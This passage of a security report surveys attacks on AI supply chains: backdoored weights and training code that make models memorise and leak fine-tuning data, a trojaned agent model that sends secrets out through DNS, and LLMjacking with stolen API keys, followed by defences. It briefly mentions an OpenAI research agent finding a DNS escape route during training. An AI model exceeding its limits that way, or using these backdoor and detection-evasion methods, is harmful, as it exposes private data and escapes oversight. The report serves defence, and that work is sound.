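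Data hidden this way is easy to destroy. Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, hid training images in the last bits of several models and recovered them perfectly from unchanged models. They could recover nothing once they compressed a model or trained it further, as developers often do before release. The attacks below use sturdier methods, most of which hold far less than 125 megabytes.

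### Pretrained weights that keep copies

Most teams download a pretrained model and fine-tune it on their own data. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed that an attacker who alters the weights before the download can make the model keep copies of that data. In their main attack, the attacker changes the model once, does not observe the training, and later inspects the finished weights.

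Training adjusts a model's weights a little after each batch of examples. In a simple part of the network, the adjustment caused by one example is a multiple of that example, so the weights briefly contain a copy of it. Thousands of later adjustments normally obscure the copy. Feng and Tramèr designed "data traps", which respond to very few examples. When an example activates a trap, the resulting adjustment stores the copy and switches the trap off, so later training doesn't change the copy.

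A trap doesn't close if the model happens to classify the example correctly. With *k* well-set traps and *C* possible classes, the attacker can expect to capture about *k*(1 − 1/*C*) examples. Feng and Tramèr put 64 traps in a small network that sorted pictures into ten classes, so they could expect to capture about 58 pictures. Most of the pictures they recovered were indistinguishable from the originals. They also recovered dozens of examples from ViT, an image model, and BERT, a language model. They had to remove part of each original model to make room for the traps, but report that this had little effect on the model's usefulness.

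These tests covered only classification models in which the victim retrains every weight. Many teams now train a small adapter instead, a method Feng and Tramèr left for later work. An attacker who could only query the model recovered whole examples from simple networks and could tell with certainty whether a particular record had been in the training data.

The study also tested differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit how much any one example can influence the model. A lower value of this limit, called ε, gives stricter protection. Some developers accept an ε above 9 because ordinary attacks reveal much less than the theory allows. With an altered model, the leak came close to the theoretical maximum, so a high ε gives little protection if developers can't trust the model they started from.

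*Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to chatbots that the attacker can only query. Before releasing the model, its provider trains it to recite queries from its training data when given a special instruction. After a customer fine-tunes the model, the same instruction makes it recite the customer's queries. The researchers tested four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on two collections of 5,000 examples. They recovered up to 76.3% of the queries word for word, or 94.9% if they already knew how the queries began. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by at most 0.7 points.

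The attack recovers the queries but not the answers. The team that summarises doctors' letters would still lose the letters, because they are its queries. The attack works because several popular training programs, by default, teach the model to predict the queries as well as the answers. A team that trained the model to predict only the answers would presumably lose much less. Zhang and colleagues tried to defend against the attack by testing the model for unusually good recitation, fine-tuning it for longer and applying differential privacy, but none of these gave adequate protection without making the model substantially worse.

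### Training code that hides data in the model

An API key is harder to extract than a sentence because it is a random string that may appear only once in the training data. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) overcame this in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning* by tampering with the Python code that comes with some models. They assumed that the victim trains on a machine with no outside connection and never publishes the weights. The attacker supplies the code and later has only an ordinary user's access to the model.

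During training, the malicious code finds text that looks like a key, a phone number or another secret. It then trains the model further to memorise each secret together with a label, which the attacker can later use to retrieve the secret. The training loss that engineers monitor excludes this extra training. The model also learns a check value for each secret, which lets the attacker tell real secrets from ones the model has made up.

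Li and colleagues planted artificial secrets in data for writing code, answering medical questions and summarising emails. They recovered between 98.4% and 100% of them from a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama, whose scores on its main tasks fell by 1% to 2.9%. Three larger models gave similar recovery rates, though one lost 6% on the coding task. The small model's capacity was limited, and recovery fell to 67% when the researchers nearly doubled the share of secrets in the text, from 0.37% to 0.68%.

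These rates measure how well the model memorised secrets that the code had already found. In a separate test on real emails from the energy company Enron, the code found 98.9% of the sensitive passages, and about one in six passages it flagged was a false alarm. An attacker would also need suitable rules for each kind of secret.

Four code scanners raised no alerts, and none of 30 reviews by two AI models identified the theft. A filter on the model's output let through 23% of the secrets in plain form and 94% after the researchers disguised them. Differential privacy with an ε of 4 stopped the attack completely but removed more than half the improvement from fine-tuning. Li and colleagues warn that malicious model code could also switch off this protection. They concede that a person who carefully traced how the code handles the data might discover the attack.

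#### GradLock

Kim and colleagues' GradLock attack copies training images directly into a model's weights. The attacker distributes a convenient training toolkit, and the victim uses it and later releases the model. Before training starts, the toolkit writes the images into part of the model's final layers, then prevents training from changing those weights. Training adjusts the other weights to compensate. Anyone who knows where the images are stored can read them from the published file in under a second.

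The researchers hid 100 images at a time in models trained on handwritten digits, everyday objects and celebrities' faces, and recovered nearly perfect copies from five types of image model. A colour image of the size they used, 64 by 64 pixels, consists of 12,288 numbers, each of which takes up a whole weight. Their usual setup had room for about 146 such images. Accuracy hardly changed with that setup, but fell by more than 7 percentage points in some models with narrow final layers.

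Unlike data in the last bits, these pictures survived later changes to the model. Storing the weights in 8 bits left them recognisable. Removing 30% of the weights made them lose some colour, and further training added noise, but a viewer could still identify the faces. Shuffling the order of the weights might defeat the attack, because the attacker would no longer know where to find the pictures.

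Kim and colleagues also argue that the altered weights look statistically normal, but their figures don't clearly support this. In the models trained on everyday objects, the standard deviation of the weights was about half that of clean models (0.106 against 0.214). An auditor with clean models for comparison might well notice the difference.

The researchers gave the toolkit to 30 final-year software students with little experience of deep learning to see whether they would notice the malicious code. Only one identified it, with help from an AI reviewer. The other figures conflict, since 16.7% reportedly tried to inspect the code while 93.3% ran it without examining or changing it. Professional engineers might do better, but the study didn't test any.

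### An extension that watches the training

Training code relies on a runtime, the software that carries out a model's calculations on a particular kind of chip. Runtimes accept extensions from other companies because no single developer could write support for every chip. Some extensions can read and change a model's numbers while it trains. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious extension that an attacker could offer on a package registry as a way to speed up training.

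(A)iSpy steals the settings used to train a language model, such as the learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the weights) and the batch size. It does not steal training data. The five settings in the experiment, chosen from lists the attacker had prepared, took up 14 bits. The extension can hide them in the finished weights or teach the model to answer nine harmless-looking questions with code words.

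Across 57 training runs with five language models, the researchers recovered every bit from the weights. Perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, changed by at most 0.0024. The hidden settings survived further training, the removal of up to half the weights, and the erasure of every weight's last bit, but the code-word version began to fade after ten rounds of clean training.

The weights version is so robust because it spreads each bit over 1,024 weights. At that rate, a model with a billion weights could hold about 122 kilobytes, compared with 125 megabytes at one bit per weight. That is enough for roughly 40 of the doctors' letters or a couple of thousand API keys, although Rahaman and colleagues did not test anything that large.

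The stolen settings have some value, since the researchers estimate that finding good ones for a model with 7 billion parameters can take up to 20 days of computing. But they measured the benefit against settings picked at random, some of which made the model worse than no fine-tuning. A skilled competitor would start from a better guess, so they would gain less from the theft.

Five malware-scanning tools did not identify the extension as malicious. Rahaman and colleagues point out that the public rules these tools use don't yet cover malicious runtime extensions. A detector that monitored summary statistics and timing during training did no better than chance.

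### A model that sends secrets itself

An AI agent can run commands, so a malicious model can steal data even if its owner publishes nothing. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) trained an adapter for Qwen3-8B, an open language model, in about three hours on a single Apple computer. The adapted model behaves normally as a chatbot. If it has a tool for running commands, it begins each conversation by reading a secret from the environment variables and sending it out in DNS lookups, the same method the fake PyTorch package used in 2022. It then answers the user's question without mentioning the theft.

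This attack sends data over the network in a form that many firewalls permit. It steals a credential rather than training data, though a storage key could give the thief access to a whole dataset.

Haryati and Zychlinski tested 45 combinations of tool format and machine setup. The model behaved as trained in all of them, including making no attempt to send data out when it had no tool. On a network that blocked everything except DNS, the secret still left the network in five of six trials. Instructions not to run commands failed in all 20 trials. The adapted model solved 12 of 12 ordinary tasks and the original solved 11, but that test is too small to detect a modest loss of quality.

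The attack failed when the researchers allowed DNS lookups only for approved names. The lookups still appeared in the network's log, so a defender reading it could also have discovered the attempt. The attack works only if software runs the model's commands without asking the user. The experiment also used a fake secret whose name the model already knew. Both researchers work for JFrog, which sells a model scanner, but their main recommendations are network controls that don't require one.

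### Why scanning the file doesn't help

The altered weights in the studies by Feng and Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, and Haryati and Zychlinski contain no code for a model scanner to find, so even a safetensors file can hold them. The code in Li and colleagues' attack mostly does arithmetic on the model's numbers, as legitimate training code does, and never opens a network connection. (A)iSpy is in the runtime, so a model scan wouldn't cover it.

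Testing the model's behaviour helps only if the test includes whatever triggers the theft. A tester who uses Haryati and Zychlinski's model as a plain chatbot will find nothing wrong. Triggering the theft in Zhang and colleagues' model requires an instruction that the tester is unlikely to guess.

Checking where the model and its software came from is more useful. Another paper called *Privacy Backdoors* (Wen et al., 2024) recommends that developers publish checksums, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file. Users could then recognise a tampered copy of a well-known model. A checksum doesn't protect them if the publisher is the attacker, or if a thief has stolen the publisher's account and can replace the checksum too.

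A team can also remove keys and passwords from its data before training, which leaves far less for Li and colleagues' attack to steal, whichever model the team uses. Refusing to use models that require their own code prevents the attack entirely, but it rules out nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face, by Li and colleagues' count. For runtimes, Rahaman and colleagues suggest switching off unused extension features and checking which extensions are loaded.

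### How realistic are these attacks?

The attacker has to get a tampered component into the victim's project and then find a way to collect the data.

| Attack | What the attacker supplies | What the victim must do | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data traps | Pretrained weights | Retrain all the weights, then release them | Dozens of training examples |
| Recited queries | A pretrained chatbot | Fine-tune it, then let outsiders query it | Up to 76.3% of 5,000 queries |
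| Tampered model code | Code that comes with a model | Run it during training, then let outsiders query the model | Over 98% of the planted secrets |
| GradLock | A training toolkit | Train with it, then release the weights | About 100 small images |
| (A)iSpy | A runtime extension | Train with it, then release the weights or let outsiders query the model | 14 bits of training settings |
| Agent model | An adapter or a complete model | Let it run commands on a machine that allows DNS lookups | One secret from the environment variables |

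Attackers could plausibly get a victim to use a tampered tool or model, since they have already poisoned popular packages and pushed a fake model to the top of Hugging Face's trending list. Getting access to the model that the victim fine-tunes is harder, as many companies use their fine-tuned models only internally. But an ordinary infostealer could provide that access, because a thief with a stolen Hugging Face token might be able to download private weights, and one with a stolen API key could query a private model.

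An attacker whose code already runs on a machine connected to the internet has little reason to hide data in a model. The LiteLLM malware uploaded what it found directly, and could take much more that way than by hiding it in a model. GradLock and the attack by Li and colleagues make the most sense against isolated systems, such as secure research environments for medical records. Researchers can't take the records out of these environments, but they can sometimes take out a trained model. Kim and colleagues say that checks on released files usually don't cover what the model's weights contain.

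These studies are all laboratory demonstrations, and none of the confirmed breaches in the previous section worked this way. In the three closest real cases that Haryati and Zychlinski cite, data or requests left a supposedly closed AI system through DNS, but nobody had tampered with the weights. Two of the cases involved products from OpenAI and Amazon. In the third, an OpenAI research agent found the route by itself during training.

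The lack of known cases is weaker evidence that these attacks don't happen than it would be for ordinary malware, because a victim who publishes a model would see nothing unusual when the thief downloads it. Still, criminals can get working keys from plain-text files on thousands of laptops, so few have needed anything this elaborate.

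## What do thieves do with stolen AI credentials?

The best-documented use of a stolen AI credential is to run models on the owner's account or sell that access to others. Security researchers call this LLMjacking, after large language models (LLMs). It is profitable because AI providers usually charge API customers for the amount of text a model reads and writes, and heavy use of the best models is expensive. Providers measure this text in tokens, which are words or parts of words and are unrelated to access tokens.

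### From a stolen key to a bill

The thief first has to find out whether the credential works and which models it gives access to. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), which summarises research by Google and its incident-response business Mandiant, describes a group that collected API keys from public GitHub repositories and tested them with requests too small to set off the owners' alerts. Someone was running similar checks on stolen AWS credentials within hours of the second LiteLLM attack, on 21 October 2026.

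A stolen key from an AI provider is usually ready to use, but the owner of a general cloud account may never have switched on its AI services. In several incidents that Mandiant investigated in 2026, the intruders switched them on themselves. A company that doesn't use AI models can therefore get a large bill for them, and it probably has no alert for that kind of spending.

Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a May 2026 case reported by the security firm CrowdStrike. An intruder with a long-term access key checked what it allowed and found the models blocked. The intruder then obtained temporary credentials, raised the account's permissions and completed the steps that the cloud service requires before a customer can use the models. Nearly 200,000 requests followed in two minutes before a rate limit slowed them. CrowdStrike said many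 of the requests appeared to come from customers whose traffic was passing through the hijacked account, which would explain the high volume.

### How sharing turned into a business

People abused stolen keys before the crime had a name. Dark Reading's *Cybercrooks Scrape OpenAI API Keys to Pirate GPT-4* describes someone who, in 2023, collected OpenAI keys from code published on Replit and shared access with an online group of more than 800 people. They boasted of finding over 1,000 working keys after going through about half the search results.

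Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in 2024. In *LLMjacking*, Brucato (2024) reported that attackers had stolen cloud credentials from a server running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites. They used the credentials to target ten hosted AI services and intended to sell the access. According to MSSP Alert, Sysdig calculated that such an attack could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day if nobody noticed. Sysdig's next report, *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, raised that figure to $100,000 and mentioned a victim who owed $30,000 after three hours. It also found that requests in these attacks had increased tenfold in July 2024.

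Most of those early figures were estimates of possible charges, but victims are now being billed amounts of this size. Google and Mandiant have seen charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million in total before the intruders lost access.

Individual customers also get large bills. Tom's Hardware describes a thief who ran up $82,314 on an account that normally cost about $180 a month. Another customer, who had a budget of $7 and a spending cap of $1,400, received a bill for $18,000, so caps don't always stop the spending.

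### The resale market

Google found that some criminals specialise in breaking in, while others run the resale services, which it calls LLM Mixers. A mixer works much like an AI gateway, but sends its customers' requests to the providers through other people's accounts. One of them, Jet Night, sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month. A supplier who gave it stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, leaving the keys' owner with a bill of nearly a million dollars. That is almost $2 a call, which suggests long prompts and expensive models.

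The supply of stolen keys is unreliable because owners revoke them when they notice the theft. Jet Night has announced several outages, and Google thinks revoked keys were the likely cause. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article, reports that some sellers promise a free replacement if a provider blocks the account.

Some of the access on sale comes from servers that never required a key. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes how one set of machines searched the internet for open AI servers, a second set tested them, and a marketplace called silver.inc sold the access through Discord and Telegram. Pillar Security, which discovered the operation, recorded 35,000 attack sessions on its honeypots between December 2025 and January 2026.

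The size of the market is uncertain. Kasada, which sells protection against automated abuse, reports that sales of paid AI accounts on the criminal marketplaces it monitors rose from six a day to 3,845 a day in the first quarter of 2026. The number of thefts may be lower, because sellers can also open accounts with false details or sell the same login to several people. Techzine reports that Google found average prices per account doubled in 2026, which is consistent with growing demand. But buyers can't rely on product names. Rapid7 found that products sold as WormGPT, supposedly an unrestricted criminal chatbot, are often simple wrappers around commercial models.

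In early 2025 Microsoft named four people, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, in a civil lawsuit against a group of alleged resellers it calls Storm-2139. According to Information Security Buzz's *The Enterprise Strikes Back*, Microsoft says they used stolen credentials to get into AI services, altered what the services would do, and resold the access to people who made harmful content, including intimate images of people who hadn't consented. These are Microsoft's allegations in a lawsuit, although it could presumably see much of the activity in its own records.

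### What criminals say on their forums

Researchers at the security company Bitsight tracked thousands of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* reports that they found a 45% increase in AI-related discussion. Mentions of three newer subjects, AI agents, MCP and indirect prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that a model will read), rose by 67%.

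Bitsight also counted ordinary crime terms for comparison, and found that mentions of ransomware fell by 49% and mentions of phishing by 8.5%. Part of the drop in ransomware mentions probably came from police action and from criminals moving to closed channels, so it doesn't show that criminals had switched to AI. These counts also don't measure how much crime takes place, because a beginner's question counts the same as an offer of working keys, and a seller who posts the same advertisement on five forums may add five mentions.

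A seller on a restricted forum advertises MONST3R-AI, an automated hacking tool that runs on someone else's AI account. The buyer enters stolen keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, sets a spending limit and supplies a list of targets, which an AI agent then searches for weaknesses. The limit could help the buyer avoid triggering the account owner's alerts. The owner pays for the attack, and the provider records the requests under the owner's name.

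The seller claims that the tool made 1,072 findings on 199 machines. The number comes from the seller's dashboard, and Bitsight couldn't verify it. A "finding" might be a serious weakness or only an outdated program. Bitsight argues that the tool would be effective even if only a small share of the findings were accurate. That is fair, since 2% would still be 21 real findings. But the advertisement is evidence only that someone is selling such a tool. Bitsight expects criminals to start selling stolen keys purely to power these scanners.

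### Does a low price mean stolen keys?

Bitsight also found a reseller called CloseRouter, which charged $0.053 per million input tokens (pieces of text that the model reads) for GLM, a Chinese model. This was about 95% less than the official price of $1.12.

CloseRouter could have offered this price without stolen keys, although it is low enough to raise suspicion. GLM is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on rented machines without a key from its developer. The official price includes whatever profit the developer wants to make, so a reseller could undercut it by accepting less. CloseRouter may also have been selling at a loss to attract customers, or running a smaller model under GLM's name, which a buyer would find hard to detect. It could also have cut its costs by running GLM on hijacked servers, as Google says a Chinese espionage group does with open-weight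 models.

A cheap offer for a closed model such as Claude is more suspicious, because a reseller can't host the model and needs access to an account. But the account may not be stolen. Okta distinguishes services that break AI providers' terms of use from the sale of stolen tokens and keys. Google argues that Jet Night can profit only by using stolen keys, because comparable legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250. The price alone doesn't prove this, since a reseller could buy a $200 subscription and collect $240 by sharing it among four customers at $60 each. The victim's bill for half a million calls is much better evidence of theft.

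| Offer | Discount | What is known about the supply |
|---|---|---|
| Jet Night's unlimited plan | 40% to 76% | Google found a supplier using stolen keys |
| silver.inc | 40% to 60% | Pillar Security traced it to exposed servers |
| Access to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on underground markets | Up to 97% | Google links the trade to stolen credentials |
| CloseRouter's GLM | About 95% | Nothing that shows theft |

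### The OpenCode Console breach

OpenCode is a free AI coding agent. Its developers also run a paid online service, OpenCode Console, where a team can store its keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. Console is a kind of AI gateway that uses these keys to forward the team's requests. A thief who breaks into it may get many customers' keys at once.

On 17 October 2026 OpenCode announced that someone had entered an old system it was shutting down. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* quotes its email warning customers that stored provider keys "may have been exposed". The company said the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had linked outside providers. It hasn't said how many people that is, and the number can't be calculated from its founder's claim of 13 million monthly users, which covers OpenCode as a whole.

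Some users say they saw unexplained charges before the announcement. Infobae's *Hackers vulneraron OpenCode* (2026) mentions a developer who reported charges of $281 on his OpenAI account and $168 on his Anthropic account, another who reported losing $1,700, and a third who lost more than $700. Anyone can post such a claim, and a key may leak in several ways. But 一色 notes a report of charges on a key that its owner had used only for OpenCode, which, if true, would suggest that the key leaked from Console. OpenAI also returned credits used during the attack, so it evidently accepted that thieves had used some of the keys.

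#### Was it distillation?

OpenCode called the breach part of "a large-scale distillation attack". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and is one way to carry out the model extraction described earlier. Developers often distill their own models, but providers generally forbid customers from using distillation to build a competing model.

Stolen keys would be useful for extracting a model, which means copying it by prompting it many times. Google says that attempts to extract its models have sometimes involved more than 100 million prompts. At a hypothetical cent per prompt, that would cost a million dollars, so an attacker has a reason to charge the prompts to other people's accounts. Spreading them over many accounts would also make them harder for the provider to spot.

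However, a motive for distillation doesn't prove that the thieves used these keys for it. UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says that OpenCode didn't explain how the attack worked and that some experts questioned the description. The charges don't distinguish distillation from resale, because a reseller's customers would run up similar bills. The prompts might, since someone distilling a model would probably send long series of systematic questions, while a reseller's customers would ask about many different subjects. Until OpenCode or a provider publishes such evidence, distillation with these keys remains a suspicion. After its own break-ins the same month, Fireworks AI suspected a group that resells access.

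### Into the owner's cloud and code

A stolen key that only allows queries to a model doesn't give a thief access to the owner's other systems, but a stolen coding assistant token might. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Symantec warns that these tokens can expose the code repositories, cloud services and build pipelines connected to a developer's account. Symantec is describing a possible risk, not attacks it has observed.

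Mandiant's investigations provide more direct evidence. Mandiant found that intruders had most often started with a cloud credential, which can open storage and databases as well as models. One intruder searched a company's data warehouse for database credentials and administrators' passwords, and carried out operations in its cloud storage that Mandiant linked to data theft. Others created hidden accounts so that they could return, including one disguised as a tool for reducing bills. Another used a flaw in a LiteLLM gateway, CVE-2026-40217, to turn ordinary keys into an administrator's credentials. A large AI bill may therefore be the first visible sign of a wider break-in, and a company that only disputes the charges could miss the other stolen data and hidden accounts.

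Tokens that AI tools hold for other services can be more dangerous than keys to models. An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, gave the AI product Context AI full read access to his Google Drive. According to OX Security, an intruder then obtained access tokens from Context AI. Vercel disclosed a breach on 19 April 2026, and its chief executive named Context AI in his account of it.

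An infostealer may have started this chain. Borecraft (2026), a small website, reports that Hudson Rock found Lumma had infected a Context AI employee's computer in February 2026, after the employee downloaded cheat scripts for the game Roblox. Trend Micro, however, puts about 22 months between the first token theft and the disclosure, which would date the theft to mid-2024. If that is right, the February infection can't have started the chain.

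### Extortion over stolen data

The Vercel case also shows that a reported ransom figure may be only an unidentified seller's asking price. Someone using the name of ShinyHunters, a well-known extortion gang, offered data supposedly from Vercel for $2 million on a criminal forum. Borecraft reports that the post later disappeared, the gang denied any involvement, and Vercel said it had received no ransom message. In the Mercor case, Lapsus$ published samples and began an auction, which is stronger evidence of attempted extortion but doesn't show that anybody paid.

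SecurityBrief reports that Google has cited thefts of proprietary models, prompts, source code and research from organisations in healthcare, government, media and technology. A thief might threaten to publish such files, but could also sell them quietly or use them.

### Who pays?

The account's owner normally gets the bill for LLMjacking, but a refund moves the cost to the provider. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lost $600,000 worth of credits that a model developer had given it free, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. So the developer bore the cost of running the models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* explains that the theft lasted three weeks because it looked like METR's own heavy testing, and METR could not cap spending on free credits.

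If the stolen credentials are for a subscription, the owner may lose part of a paid usage allowance instead of money. According to 0dev's *Anthropic Confirms Hackers Stole Session Keys to Drain Claude User Quotas*, attackers used stolen sessions to create new tokens for Claude Code. 0dev is a little-known site, but its claim is plausible because Anthropic found cases of intruders using up customers' allowances.

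The victim's loss can be far larger than the thief's income. Jet Night would need more than 16,000 customers paying $60 to collect the $1 million that one victim owed after eight hours. CrowdStrike thinks some attackers run up bills purely to cause harm, which it calls cost harvesting. But one can't tell from a bill whether the thief wanted to hurt the owner or didn't care.

| Use | Who bears the cost | Best evidence |
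|---|---|---|
| Running models or reselling access | The account's owner, or the provider after a refund | Direct, from bills and Mandiant's investigations |
| Powering hacking tools | The owner, and the people attacked | A seller's advertisement with unverified results |
| Distillation with stolen keys | The owner for the queries, and the provider whose model someone imitates | OpenCode's suspicion |
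| Entering the owner's cloud and code | The owner, and anyone whose data is there | Direct, from Mandiant's investigations |
| Extortion | The owner, and the people in the data | Offers to sell data, with no confirmed payment |

The JetBrains plugins may belong in the first row too, if Makari's theory about their paid tier is right.

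## Which defences would have stopped these attacks?

A poisoned package does harm only if someone installs it, its code runs, the code finds secrets and sends them out, and a thief then uses them. Blocking any of these steps can prevent the harm.

Eric Paulsen of Coder gave Help Net Security a list of measures that address most steps of these attacks: installing packages only from an internal store of approved versions, deleting build machines after each job, using credentials that expire within an hour, and blocking outbound connections to unapproved addresses. With these in place, he says, a compromised package "has very little to steal and nowhere to send it". The attacks on record mostly support his advice, but each measure has gaps and makes extra work for somebody.

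### Installing: pins, delays and mirrors

If a project's list of dependencies names a package without a version, pip normally installs the newest release. A pinned dependency names one exact version, so a malicious new release has no effect until someone changes the pin. LiteLLM says that pinned dependencies protected companies running its official Docker image in March 2026. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that the company's own build pipeline, however, installed the Trivy scanner without a pinned version.

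Version pins also have to cover indirect dependencies. SOCRadar (2026) points out that an unpinned copy of LiteLLM, installed as a dependency of a tool such as MLflow or CrewAI, was enough to infect a machine. A lock file lists the exact version of every package in the project, including those installed by other packages.

The code behind a version label can change, as it did when attackers redirected Trivy's tags. A stricter pin includes a checksum of the code, so that the installer rejects anything that doesn't match. This would have blocked the code behind the redirected tags, but it wouldn't have protected a team that updated its pins while the malicious code was available. Someone also has to keep the pins up to date, or the project will keep running versions with known flaws.

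A waiting period makes installing a malicious release much less likely. The installer ignores any release younger than a set age, such as three days, in the hope that somebody will discover the malicious ones first. ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026) reports that the Japanese company GMO Flatt Security enforces a three-day wait for users of its Takumi Guard service, and that the October attack on LiteLLM harmed none of them. The company is promoting its own product, but the claim is easy to believe because PyPI quarantined the release within two hours.

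| Attack | How long the malicious version was available | Would a three-day wait have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's false dependency, December 2022 | About five days | No, but a week would have |
| False Alibaba toolkits, May 2025 | Less than 24 hours | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 40 minutes to several hours | Yes |
| Tensorlake, October 2026 | Detected after about 11 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI, 2 hours 34 minutes as Docker images | Yes, if the wait also covered Docker images |
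| agent-framework, November 2026 | 31 and 8 minutes | Yes |
| JetBrains plugins, 2025 to 2026 | Months, for the oldest | No |

The Tensorlake figure comes from Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), a law firm's summary of an attack on the npm package for a service that runs AI agents. People downloaded that package about 12,000 times a week, so at the average rate only about 13 downloads would have occurred in the 11 minutes. A waiting period would not have helped with Trivy's redirected tags, because they attached new code to old version labels.

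The main drawback of waiting to install new releases is that it also delays security fixes. Attackers first tried to exploit the LiteLLM database flaw, CVE-2026-42208, more than five days after the company published its own warning, when the fix was already out. A three-day wait would have let teams install the fix in time, but a longer one might not have. Teams can make an exception for urgent fixes, although an attacker can describe a malicious release as an urgent fix.

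If ordinary users waited before installing new releases, security companies would still scan for malware, but users would discover it by accident less often. Security companies caught the agent-framework release by examining it, whereas an engineer discovered the March attack on LiteLLM because the package crashed his machine.

An internal mirror gives a team more control because developers' machines download packages from a company-run server that holds only approved versions. In SC Media's *PyPI repositories targeted by malicious 'Chimera-Sandbox Extensions'*, Mike McGuire of the security firm Black Duck recommended this arrangement after a 2025 attack on developers of AI applications. A mirror would also have prevented the dependency-confusion attack on PyTorch, provided that pip could look only there.

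How well a company's PyPI mirror protects it depends on how the company approves packages. A mirror that automatically copies every new release will copy malicious ones too, and may keep supplying them after PyPI removes them. If people review each version, engineers have to wait for the review, and the reviewer may miss malware in a package with thousands of files. A mirror for Python packages also doesn't block a malicious code-editor extension or a command that a developer copies from a fake installation page.

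### What signing and trusted publishing prove

Signing lets users check who produced a file. The publisher's build pipeline calculates a checksum of the finished package and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed the package and that nobody has changed it since.

With trusted publishing, a project's owner tells PyPI which repository and pipeline may publish the package. When the pipeline makes a release, its build service gives it a signed identity token. PyPI checks that the token matches the registered repository and pipeline, then issues a temporary permission to upload. Trusted publishing would have stopped the March attack on LiteLLM only if the company had also deleted its permanent publishing token.

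Both methods verify where a package came from but don't check what its code does, so the malicious LiteLLM release of October had a valid signature.

Comparing the package with its public source code would have been more useful. ITmedia reports that GMO Flatt Security did this and found three files in the PyPI package that weren't in the GitHub code for the same version. The same comparison would have exposed the agent-framework malware. But legitimate packages often contain files that the build process generated, so an automatic comparison will raise false alarms. It also won't detect malware that the attacker has put in the public source code as well.

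#### What LiteLLM and the registries changed

LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key two days after the October attack, before it moved to keyless signing. It also said it was revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA. That would deal with existing forgotten keys like the one behind the October attack, but not with keys forgotten later.

On 2 November LiteLLM announced a change in how often it releases new versions and a trial of a version with long-term support. Users of a version that changes less often have fewer updates to install, which should make a waiting period before installing them less inconvenient. On 23 November LiteLLM announced that the security consultancy Trail of Bits had helped it strengthen its software and that fixes were coming.

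LiteLLM has also opened a private registry for organisations. Attackers with AI agents can quickly work out from a public fix how to exploit a flaw, so LiteLLM plans to distribute fixes for the most severe flaws through the registry before publishing them. Organisations with access can then patch before the fix is public, but everyone else remains exposed for longer without knowing it.

The public registries have been quick to remove malicious versions, but their speed hasn't improved steadily. PyPI took longer to act on LiteLLM in October than the shortest estimate for March, but then quarantined both agent-framework releases in about half an hour or less. Mishcon de Reya reports that the malicious Tensorlake release disappeared from npm and a clean one replaced it, but doesn't mention any change to npm's publishing rules.

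### Running: disposable machines and safer files

A build service starts a disposable build machine from a clean image, runs one job on it and then deletes it, along with any malware. Deleting the machine would have removed the October LiteLLM backdoor, which ITmedia says checked a file on GitHub every hour for further instructions.

Deleting a build machine after each job doesn't recover what malware has already sent, and an infostealer may need only seconds. ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* reports that the security firm CloudSEK counted 434,000 build pipelines whose secrets the March attack may have exposed, though CloudSEK stressed that exposure doesn't prove an organisation was compromised. Even so, many build services already use a new machine for every job, so that practice can't have given much protection.

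Disposable machines can raise the risk of infection because they reinstall their packages for each job. An unpinned project that runs 50 jobs a day is far more likely than a server updated once a month to download a malicious release that is available for only 40 minutes. Teams that use disposable machines therefore have more reason to pin their dependencies.

Separating the steps of a build helps more. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* lists a shared build environment among the causes of the March attack. If the Trivy scan had run on a machine without the PyPI publishing token, the tampered scanner couldn't have stolen the token. Separation takes extra work, because maintainers have to decide which secrets each step needs and fix the builds that fail when a step lacks one.

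Isolation is harder to arrange on a laptop. Tensorlake's service runs agents' code in a sealed-off environment, but developers install the package that connects to the service directly on their own machines. Mishcon de Reya notes that the malware ran during that installation. Working entirely inside a container with no keys in it would have given a developer some protection, but that setup is less convenient.

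Safe model formats prevent one way of running malware. A team that loaded only safetensors files would have avoided all 91 malicious models that Zhao and colleagues found, but it would also have had to convert or give up many legitimate models. The rule wouldn't have protected anyone from the fake Privacy Filter, whose victims ran a script by hand.

### Finding secrets: leave less to find

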